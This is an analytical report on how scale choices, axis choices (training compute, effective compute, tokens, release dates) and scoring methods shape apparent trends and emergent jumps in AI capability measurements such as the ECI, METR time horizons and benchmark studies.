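Researchers who study human tests have argued for decades over whether the distances between fitted abilities mean anything. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes two positions. One is that the distances have no meaning of their own, because any increasing transformation of the abilities gives an equally valid model. The other is that statements about log-odds are meaningful as they stand, so it is a fact about two students that one has twice the other's odds of answering correctly. Lewis accepts that a test whose questions all had the same slope would provide an interval scale, but only for answering questions, which may be related to real mathematical ability in almost any increasing way. The ECI doesn't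 provide such a scale because its benchmarks differ in slope, as ARC-AGI and WeirdML do.

Reasonable scales can give very different values for the same performance. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) uses data from a law school admission test in which one person answered 60% of the questions correctly, stood 39% of the way along the fitted ability scale and ranked at the 23rd percentile of the group.

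Treating ordinal scores as if they were evenly spaced can even produce the wrong ranking. Suppose a judge scores two answers from one chatbot at 5 and 5 out of 10, and two from another at 2 and 9. The second chatbot has the higher average, 5.5. But if the judge's 9 would be only a 7 on an evenly spaced scale, the second chatbot's average drops to 4.5, below the first's 5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely make this mistake, and that more data can't correct it.

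Ability scales agree more easily on the order of models than on the distances between them. *Messier* (2026) built an ability scale from a separate collection of results for AI agents, using a logistic model without slopes, and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 models. It compared only ranks because the two scales draw on different benchmarks, so the result supports the ECI's ordering of models but provides little evidence about the distances between them.

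Rank alone is a poor measure of speed, though. Lewis points out that replacing ECI values with ranks hardly changes the graph, because the two have a correlation of about 0.97. But if one company released a strong model as a hundred small upgrades instead of all at once, the top rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one, even though the final model would be the same.

The rescaling result limits how far this argument applies. Comparing the sizes of two leaps requires an interval scale, and so does identifying a bend or an average speed-up. Finding a kink and measuring the ratio of slopes at it requires only a fixed, smooth relationship between ability and the measure. Of Lewis's claims, therefore, only the claim that benchmarks change along with the models casts doubt on kinks. Lewis also uses this claim to explain the apparent acceleration of 2024.

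### Hours, doublings and points

Time horizons look like the best candidate for a natural scale, because an hour is the same everywhere. An earlier forum post, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, lists them among the few measures with reasonably natural units, unlike benchmarks that collect assorted problems and report the share solved. On the 300-problem FrontierMath, a jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. That could be a real acceleration in mathematics, or one new skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems.

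Lewis replies that METR's time horizon is closer to an ordinary score than it seems. Across the models METR tested, the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost linearly with the share of tasks completed, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points. A steady rise in score therefore becomes exponential growth in hours. On this view, the ECI's gently rising line and the steep time-horizon curve show basically the same trend on different vertical axes.

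The 6 points are about what we would expect from the make-up of METR's original task set. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings, so if they were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would contain 6% of them. The exponential growth is still not an artifact, because METR measured how long people took, and nothing forced a model that solved another 6% of the tasks to solve the ones that take people twice as long. But the same results can accurately be shown as a straight line or as an exponential curve, depending on the vertical axis.

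Lewis thinks the straight line is the more sensible reading. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so a task that takes ten times as long need not be ten times as difficult. Treating hours as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between the 2-second horizon of 2019 and Opus 4.5.

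The choice of axis matters just as much for larger jumps. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 was 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 was 1.0 above GPT-4, so the later jump was about 1.6 times the earlier one. Lewis puts the ratio at about 30 when the jumps are measured in hours. Many users thought the later jump was smaller. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data distorted the estimates for older models. Lewis gives the simpler explanation that the distances come from the model's assumptions, so there is no reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

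### Scales that predict

One commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that temperature scales are conventional too. A gas thermometer and one based on electrical conductivity can each seem linear but agree only at the two points where their makers set them to match. The commenter added that engineers list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking it. AI seemed more complex to the commenter, but open to the same approach. Another replied that basically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. A third, who had not read much of the essay, was fairly sure that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, with linear progress on one equivalent to exponential progress on the other.

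The engineering reply suggests judging a scale by its predictions. Ho and colleagues tested their index this way, fitting a straight line from the index to the logarithm of METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for the log-odds of GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. To the extent that the relationship is a straight line, the two measures differ only by a shift and a stretch, so an average speed-up on the index is the same speed-up in doublings of the time horizon. But a straight-line fit can't rule out a distortion that both measures share.

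Hernández-Orallo tries to avoid conventional units with a new test in which models continue sequences and each sequence's difficulty is measured in bits. The difficulty is the length of a description of the rule behind the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens a reference language model needs to apply the rule, using whichever description gives the smallest total. An item's difficulty can therefore be stated before any model has solved it. Across 12 models, success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and the models' abilities in bits had a correlation of 0.76 with the ECI.

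Bits have a true zero, so this is a ratio scale. But each extra bit doubles the amount of search needed to find the answer. An analyst could just as well plot the amount of search, and steady progress in bits would then appear exponential. Even with a natural unit, the analyst still has to choose between plotting a quantity and plotting its logarithm.

For many purposes, what users value can settle that choice. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch of work, a measure that can't go above 100%. The other wants the longest task the agent can finish at a tolerable error rate, which has no upper limit. If a task consists of n independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the length that an agent completes half the time is

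n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5% raises this length from 69 steps to 138. The first engineer gains half a percentage point per step and may hardly notice, while the second can hand over tasks twice as long. If each plotted their own measure, they could disagree about whether progress had stalled, and each would be right about the kind of performance they needed.

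Money is an even more direct measure of value, and Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress. But a trend may be unsustainable even when its unit is meaningful. One of the replies noted that if the trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, the company's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

When no single scale is clearly right, analysts can report how their result changes across several. Survey researchers face the same problem with happiness ratings, since the step from 6 to 7 may not equal the step from 7 to 8. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends that they routinely report whether a finding holds when the answers are rescaled in ways that preserve their order. The same check would suit AI trends. A doubling of the average rate disappears if a unit above the break represents, on average, half as much progress as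 a unit below it. Between scores of 1% and 90%, the size of a Gompertz unit relative to a logistic unit varies by a factor of 4.4, enough for switching scales to create or hide a doubling. Between 50% and 90%, the factor is only 1.3, so a doubling on either scale would still be at least a 1.5-fold speed-up on the other.

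## Choosing the horizontal axis

Most capability trends are plotted against release date, so they combine the effects of everything that makes newer models better. Plotting capability against an input such as training compute can separate some of these causes. It can also remove a kink in the trend, which a smooth rescaling of the vertical axis can't do.

### Compute and methods

Suppose that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as Ho and colleagues assume:

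C = k·ln F + b

Here C is capability and F is training compute. The slope k is the gain per unit of log compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods, meaning both algorithms and data. If k stays the same, capability rises each year by

k·g + m

where g is the year's growth in ln F and m is the year's rise in b. In words, progress over time is the gain per unit of log compute, times the growth of log compute, plus the gain from better methods.

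On Ho and colleagues' original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart, k is about 0.17 and m is about 0.30 a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so g is about 1.6. The formula gives 0.27 units a year from compute and 0.30 from methods. The total, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured for frontier models.

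A third possible axis is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the saving from better methods. If new methods reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with them has effective compute equal to ten times its training compute. In the notation above, the logarithm of effective compute is ln F + b/k.

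| Horizontal axis | Slope of the trend | What can change without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Time | k·g + m | g and m, if the changes cancel out |
| Log training compute | k + m/g | g, if methods stand still |
| Log effective compute | k | g and m |

Effective compute is a risky axis for finding breaks. If an analyst estimates the saving from the same capability scores that go on the vertical axis, the points must fall on a straight line, because ln F + b/k equals C/k. Even a very large change in methods would not show up as a break. The axis is informative only if the estimate of the saving comes from another source, such as controlled training experiments.

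### When replotting removes a kink

Suppose methods stay fixed, k is 0.17, and developers who had been increasing training compute 4-fold a year start increasing it 16-fold a year. The annual growth of log compute doubles from 1.39 to 2.77, so the annual gain in capability rises from 0.24 units to 0.47. This faster growth in compute causes a real kink in the plot of capability against time. The plot against log compute remains a straight line, because every 4-fold increase still adds 0.24 units.

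Now suppose that compute grows 4-fold a year throughout, and a new method adds 0.39 units at any level of compute, as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. The trend steps up by 0.39 against both time and compute. If researchers instead start to find improvements twice as fast, raising m from 0.30 to 0.60, the slope becomes about 1.56 times steeper on both axes.

Both cases follow because the slope against a new axis equals the slope against time divided by the rate at which the new axis variable increases over time. Replotting therefore removes a true kink only if that rate changes at the same date and by the same factor.

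That second condition often fails because methods keep improving. If they add 0.30 units a year while compute growth rises from 4-fold to 16-fold a year, the yearly gain rises from 0.54 to 0.77 units, or 1.44-fold. Log compute now grows twice as fast, so the slope against it falls to 0.72 of its earlier value. An analyst looking only at the compute plot might conclude that compute had become less useful, when compute growth had sped up and methods had kept improving at the same rate.

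An opposite kink may be coming. Epoch AI found that developers have lengthened their training runs about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If developers didn't compensate with more chips, compute growth would drop from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. With the values above, capability would grow about 10% more slowly, which would be very hard to detect in a frontier series.

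### Estimating the two terms

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. One way to separate them is to compare models that a developer trained with the same recipe at different sizes.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 publicly available models from 21 families. They reduced the models' scores on standard benchmarks to a few underlying abilities. The leading one, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three explained about 97%. Within each family, they modeled these abilities as

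S = θ·ln F + ν

where S is the set of abilities, and θ and ν differ from family to family. All families share the same abilities, in other words, but differ in how efficiently they turn compute into them. The straight line explained over 90% of the variation in the leading ability within each family.

Ruan and colleagues could then predict results on harder tasks from S alone, without knowing a model's compute. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. But S is a poor horizontal axis for detecting a general acceleration. If all abilities began to improve twice as fast, S and performance on the harder tasks would speed up together, so the plot would look the same.

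Ho and colleagues reduced S to a single number and used the family comparison to measure speed. They had enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. They averaged the three slopes to get k, then calculated b for other models and measured how fast b rose at the frontier. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute of the final training run understates the total compute used to produce them.

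| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly saving in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6-fold |

The saving is e^(m/k), so small differences in k produce large differences in the saving. A lower k means that compute explains less of the progress and methods explain more. The estimates differ less when expressed as the share of progress that came from methods. With compute growing 5-fold a year, that share is about 45% using LLaMA 2's values and 67% using LLaMA 3.1's.

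Other estimation choices widen the range. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all models at once, they got 0.22 and a saving of only 2.7-fold a year. They expected this k to be too high, because this method attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave a 20-fold saving. Tracking the compute needed for a fixed level of capability gave savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, depending on the level.

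Estimates from other sources disagree almost as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses judgment to weight the rates at different capability levels. Epoch AI's survey gives a final estimate of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

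This uncertainty affects how much of a break compute can explain. Suppose a new model lands 0.4 units above the trend and had ten times the expected compute. With LLaMA 2's k, the extra compute would add 0.46 units, enough to explain the whole jump. With LLaMA 3.1's k, it would add 0.28 units, leaving almost a third of the jump unexplained.

### Methods that work better at scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. So the Transformer had a steeper slope, which corresponds to a higher k and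 not only a higher b.

When a method raises k, its advantage over the old method keeps growing as developers add compute, even if nobody discovers anything new. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 compute levels and estimated a total 3,360-fold saving relative to LSTMs. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that saving came from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

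The measured speed of progress in methods then depends on the baseline. In one of their examples, a series of Transformers has a further efficiency improvement. Its advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. The 63% comes from growth in compute. If compute grew 16-fold a year instead of 4-fold, the figure would be about 166%, and an analyst could mistake a rise in spending for faster progress in methods.

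This evidence involves a long extrapolation. The Epoch AI survey points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions concern models at around 10^23. It also suggests that much of the saving comes from better data, which the experiments didn't test. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat k·g and m as fully independent. Ruan and colleagues had already allowed for this by giving each family its own slope, while Ho and colleagues used a common k because they had too little data to do otherwise.

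### Why training compute became a poorer axis

Until 2024, most training compute went to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training's share at 90 to 99%. Reasoning models changed how much capability a given amount of training compute adds. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably built it. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. With a k of 0.17, 10% more compute should add 0.016 units of capability, but the two models are 0.51 apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so the rise from GPT-4o to o1 looks almost vertical on a compute axis.

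Switching the axis from release date to training compute can even reverse the order of models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI got better results from a smaller model by concentrating on reinforcement learning, partly because competition left it little time to do the same with a larger one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. At a growth rate of 5-fold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would have increased 56-fold over the same period.

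This slowdown creates a false break on the compute axis. If the compute of the best models grows only threefold in two and a half years while methods keep adding 0.30 units a year, the slope against log compute becomes about 2.4 times steeper than it was with fivefold yearly growth, even though k and m haven't changed.

Adding reinforcement learning compute to pre-training compute causes another false break. In an illustration from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, an increase of 9%. Once the two kinds of training use equal compute, as xAI's charts suggested for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. If both increases brought the same gain in capability, the gain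 per unit of log total compute would still drop about 20-fold, making reinforcement learning look exhausted when it was not.

Separate axes for pre-training and reinforcement learning would avoid this and help explain any acceleration that began in late 2024. Training compute for frontier models has no known kink at that time, so by the rule above, plotting capability against it can't remove a kink from the trend. Epoch AI reports that growth in new chip capacity slowed from about 6-fold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, but a slowdown wouldn't explain an acceleration. Reasoning training is a better candidate. Epoch AI estimated that compute for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, and its *How far can reasoning models scale?* forecast that this would slow to about 4-fold a year once reasoning made up most of training. The axis would then have one kink where the rapid growth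 began and another where it ended.

Developers don't publish enough to carry out the test. Ord notes that OpenAI removed the absolute compute figures from its charts of o1's training, and the Epoch AI survey found too little public data on compute after pre-training to estimate any trend. Without F, outsiders see only the sum k·ln F + b, so they can't tell whether a surprisingly good model had ten times more compute or a method that gave the same improvement.

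Even an accurate figure for the final run would leave a lot out. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, and producing the synthetic data took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget. Experiments are a much larger omission. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Company-wide spending is easier to find, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists yearly growth of 4-fold at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, but these totals don't show how much went into any one model.

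### Compute spent while answering

A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it works on each question. Ord found that letting a model use 100 times as much compute to answer typically raises its score from about 20% to 80% on benchmarks that demand reasoning. The same improvement takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. These figures are rough and partly read off OpenAI's charts, and some models' scores level off well below 80% on some benchmarks.

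A trend that uses each model's best score combines the effects of better models and larger token budgets. If testers allow ten times as many tokens from one year to the next, scores can jump even if the models haven't changed. Plotting score against tokens gives each model a curve instead of a point. A better model reaches the same score with fewer tokens, so its curve lies further to the left. For example, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of o3's.

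With tokens per answer on the horizontal axis, the arrival of reasoning models looks less dramatic. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model. At the same number of tokens, the newer model was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from answers about 30 times longer. That advantage is still real, because reinforcement learning enabled the model to make good use of a longer answer. Comparing the two models only at the older one's token budget would therefore leave out a large part of the advance, while comparing them only at their best settings would hide the cost of the longer answers, which users pay with every question.

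### Release dates

Even on a time axis, the measured rate of progress depends on release dates, which are business decisions. In the data behind Epoch AI's frontier trend, o1-mini (September 2024) has an ECI of 136.6, o1 (December) 142.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) 144.6 and o3 (April) 147.1. The rates between successive releases are 23, 7 and 55 points a year. If OpenAI had released o3 two months later, the last rate would have been 12 points a year. Some of this variation is also measurement error, since the uncertainty ranges for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap.

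A gradual change in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can change the slope of a trend plotted by release date. Suppose developers' best finished models improve at a steady rate, but the wait before release shrinks from eight months to two over two years. The public then sees 30 months of progress in 24 months, an apparent speed-up of 25%. When the wait stops shrinking, the trend returns to its old slope, which looks like a slowdown.

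This effect can't last indefinitely. To make the rate of progress appear to double, the release delay would have to shrink by a month for every month that passed, so an eight-month delay would be gone after eight months. A shrinking delay alone can't explain a doubled rate that lasts two years unless the delay was at least two years to begin with.

Release delays don't change a model's position on a plot of benchmark scores against training compute, because neither axis is a date. But they can still badly distort estimates of how fast methods improve. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues warn that a careless analyst could read this as a fivefold saving every month, or about 244 million-fold a year (5^12).

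## Sudden jumps as models grow

Apparent breaks also occur on plots of score against model size rather than time. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a plot of score against model size or training compute, the score stays near chance up to some point and then climbs well above it. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci credit Wei and colleagues with a list of 137 such abilities.

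Three-digit addition is a well-known example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Such jumps worry safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. This worry combines three separate questions: whether the score jumps, whether the underlying skill jumps, and whether anyone could have predicted either.

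### How exact scoring produces a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument has four premises:

- As models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly, so the chance of getting any one token right rises smoothly.
- Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. By the calculation behind the Gompertz curve, an answer of L tokens then scores p^L, where p is the accuracy per token.
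- A test with N questions can't reliably detect success rates below about 1/N, so weak models seem to score zero.
- Researchers test few large models, so their plots skip the sizes at which the score was rising.

For an answer of ten tokens, p^L gives these results:

| Accuracy per token | All ten tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
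| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, accuracy per token rises by 15 points and the number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5, but the exact-match score rises by about 1, then 9, then 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row would get every question wrong about nine times out of ten. Anyone who saw that result would probably conclude that the model lacked the ability altogether.

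Each multiple-choice question has only one answer to get right, so jumps in these tests need another explanation. The usual score counts a question as correct if the model gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% turns a wrong answer into a right one. If many questions switch at about the same model size, the score jumps. The Brier score changes much less over the same rise. For two options, it is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so it improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

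The addition scores fit this account quite well. If loss per token falls as a power of model size, the negative logarithm of the score should shrink by the same factor each time model size doubles. It shrank by a factor of 1.7 per doubling between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by 1.9 between 13 and 175 billion. Three points can't confirm the formula, but they lie close to a smooth curve with no threshold. The jump from 8% to 80% also covers a 13-fold increase in size with no model in between.

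### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump suddenly as the models grew. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved steadily with size. When they added test questions, every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

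They also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92% of cases. That figure would be high anyway if most tasks used those two metrics, so a direct comparison is better evidence. On tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The survey also raises a problem of selection, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which to look for a jump, and some would show one by chance.

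For the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues expressly did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

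### Disputes over the rescoring

Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps vanished. They argue that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, by their count, but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plot with extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look smooth.

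Both points are fair, but they concern exact-match accuracy, which did rise a great deal, and someone who needs correct sums can't use partly correct ones. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that this rise doesn't require a jump in accuracy per token, and a logarithmic axis doesn't affect that claim. The two largest GPT-3 models in the plots also differ 26-fold in size, so neither plot can show how suddenly performance changed between them.

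Another objection concerns the criterion for emergence in the BIG-Bench survey. The emergence score divides the gap between the best and worst results by the size of a typical step from one model to the next:

emergence score = (highest − lowest)/√(median squared step)

According to Berti and colleagues, a case needed an emergence score above 100 to count. They suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify, but their own example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90% gets only 8.5. The formula is unsuited to small numbers of models. Three models that improve evenly get a 2, while the three in the addition example get 1.5. The count of five metrics out of 39 is therefore weak evidence for either side, but the hand-annotated list doesn't depend on the formula.

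Wei and colleagues also found jumps in tasks scored with partial credit, including naming chemical elements and translating French into English. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth measure. BLEU, a standard translation score, also showed a jump in French-to-English translation. It compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation and can fall to zero when no four-word run matches. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, BLEU dropped sharply after a small rise in errors per token. So the jump in translation, at least, may also be an effect of the measure.

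### Thresholds in training loss

A jump that still appears on a truly continuous measure is harder to attribute to the choice of measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such jumps by plotting scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. On each benchmark, all three models followed nearly the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about the same as a larger one with the same loss.

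On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually, which is a kink rather than a step in this report's terms.

Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval tests with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but not because the models had learned anything about the questions. On a four-option test, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Only a score below 0.75 shows any skill, and the models didn't score that low until the loss reached the threshold.

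This weakens the LaMDA result. Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing baseline, so the smooth Brier curves may have hidden a threshold. However, their calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores. Earlier work in which the probability of correct answers rose smoothly has the same problem, because the wrong options also became more probable and the two began to diverge only at the end of training. For a multiple-choice test, smooth progress on a continuous measure is therefore evidence against a jump in skill only if the measure compares right options with wrong ones.

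The evidence for a threshold is limited. Du and colleagues applied the continuous measures only to the two exams, so the GSM8K threshold could still come from exact-match scoring. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and how they split it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure derived from loss, but very different abilities.

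A more controlled experiment, which Berti and colleagues attribute to Gu and colleagues (2025), mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text. Gu and colleagues explain this by a model's limited capacity, which it allocates among the kinds of text it learns from. This kind of memorization, at least, does seem to jump as models grow.

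### Luck in training

Scaling plots usually show a single training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the runs with different random seeds, which determine a model's initial values and the order of its training data. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results split into two groups, with some runs succeeding and others failing. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score of those runs, mostly rose gradually.

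Suppose that successful training runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and that the chance of success at five successive model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of 5% or 90%. There is a 57% chance that these scores jump once from 5% to 90% and stay there. Another developer using the same method could easily find the jump at a different size.

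The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They also found a real threshold in model size, with successful runs appearing abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead of depth. Most runs still failed at those sizes, and a majority succeeded only in larger models, so a plot with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum size needed for success.

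To test a larger language model, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and output layer of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained it further in 80 runs with different random seeds. When practice questions for MMLU made up 10% of the training text, some runs scored near 0% and others 25% or more. The runs' losses also formed separate groups. A model three times as large reliably scored around 25% or more on the same mixture. A score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model didn't give valid answers, so the split was mainly between runs that had learned the answer format and runs that hadn't, and is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

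Nobody can afford hundreds of runs of a frontier model, so it is unknown how many published jumps were due to luck. There is some evidence that seeds usually matter less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of full training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially.

### Practice on the test task

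Training models on a test's format can also move a threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They define training on the test task as using knowledge of the evaluation in training, for example by adding question-and-answer text or choosing data that improves benchmark scores. The term doesn't cover training on leaked test questions.

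With equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between old and new models fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. An analyst would have credited the original difference to better methods, but much of it came from more training on similar questions.

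The same treatment gradually removed the emergent jumps. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that with enough training on the test task, accuracy on MMLU starts to rise at a much smaller scale. The treatment also removed jumps that a change of metric could not explain. The training compute at which accuracy jumps therefore depends partly on the training data, and a jump at 10 billion parameters doesn't mean that smaller models can't learn the task.

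It is less clear whether the small models already had the skill. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this with ARC and HellaSwag. When they scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation, newer models had no advantage. When they listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. This suggests that the multiple-choice format understated what older models could do. The GSM8K result doesn't support the same conclusion, because training on 600,000 practice problems could well improve mathematical ability itself.

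Format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' threshold either, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with prompts much like MMLU's. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer while MMLU requires outside knowledge. The cleanest test of the two explanations would be to give their models the same practice and see whether the threshold at 2.2 moves.

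### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for the mechanism behind a skill and watch it form. They usually do this during a single training run, so the horizontal axis is training time and the results are only indirect evidence of what happens as models grow.

The best-known case concerns induction heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, so after the sequence A B C A B, it would predict C. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues in which these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and the models abruptly became better at using long contexts during the same period. This improvement was measured as a difference in loss, which is continuous, so exact-match scoring can't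 be responsible for it. There was only a small bump in overall training loss.

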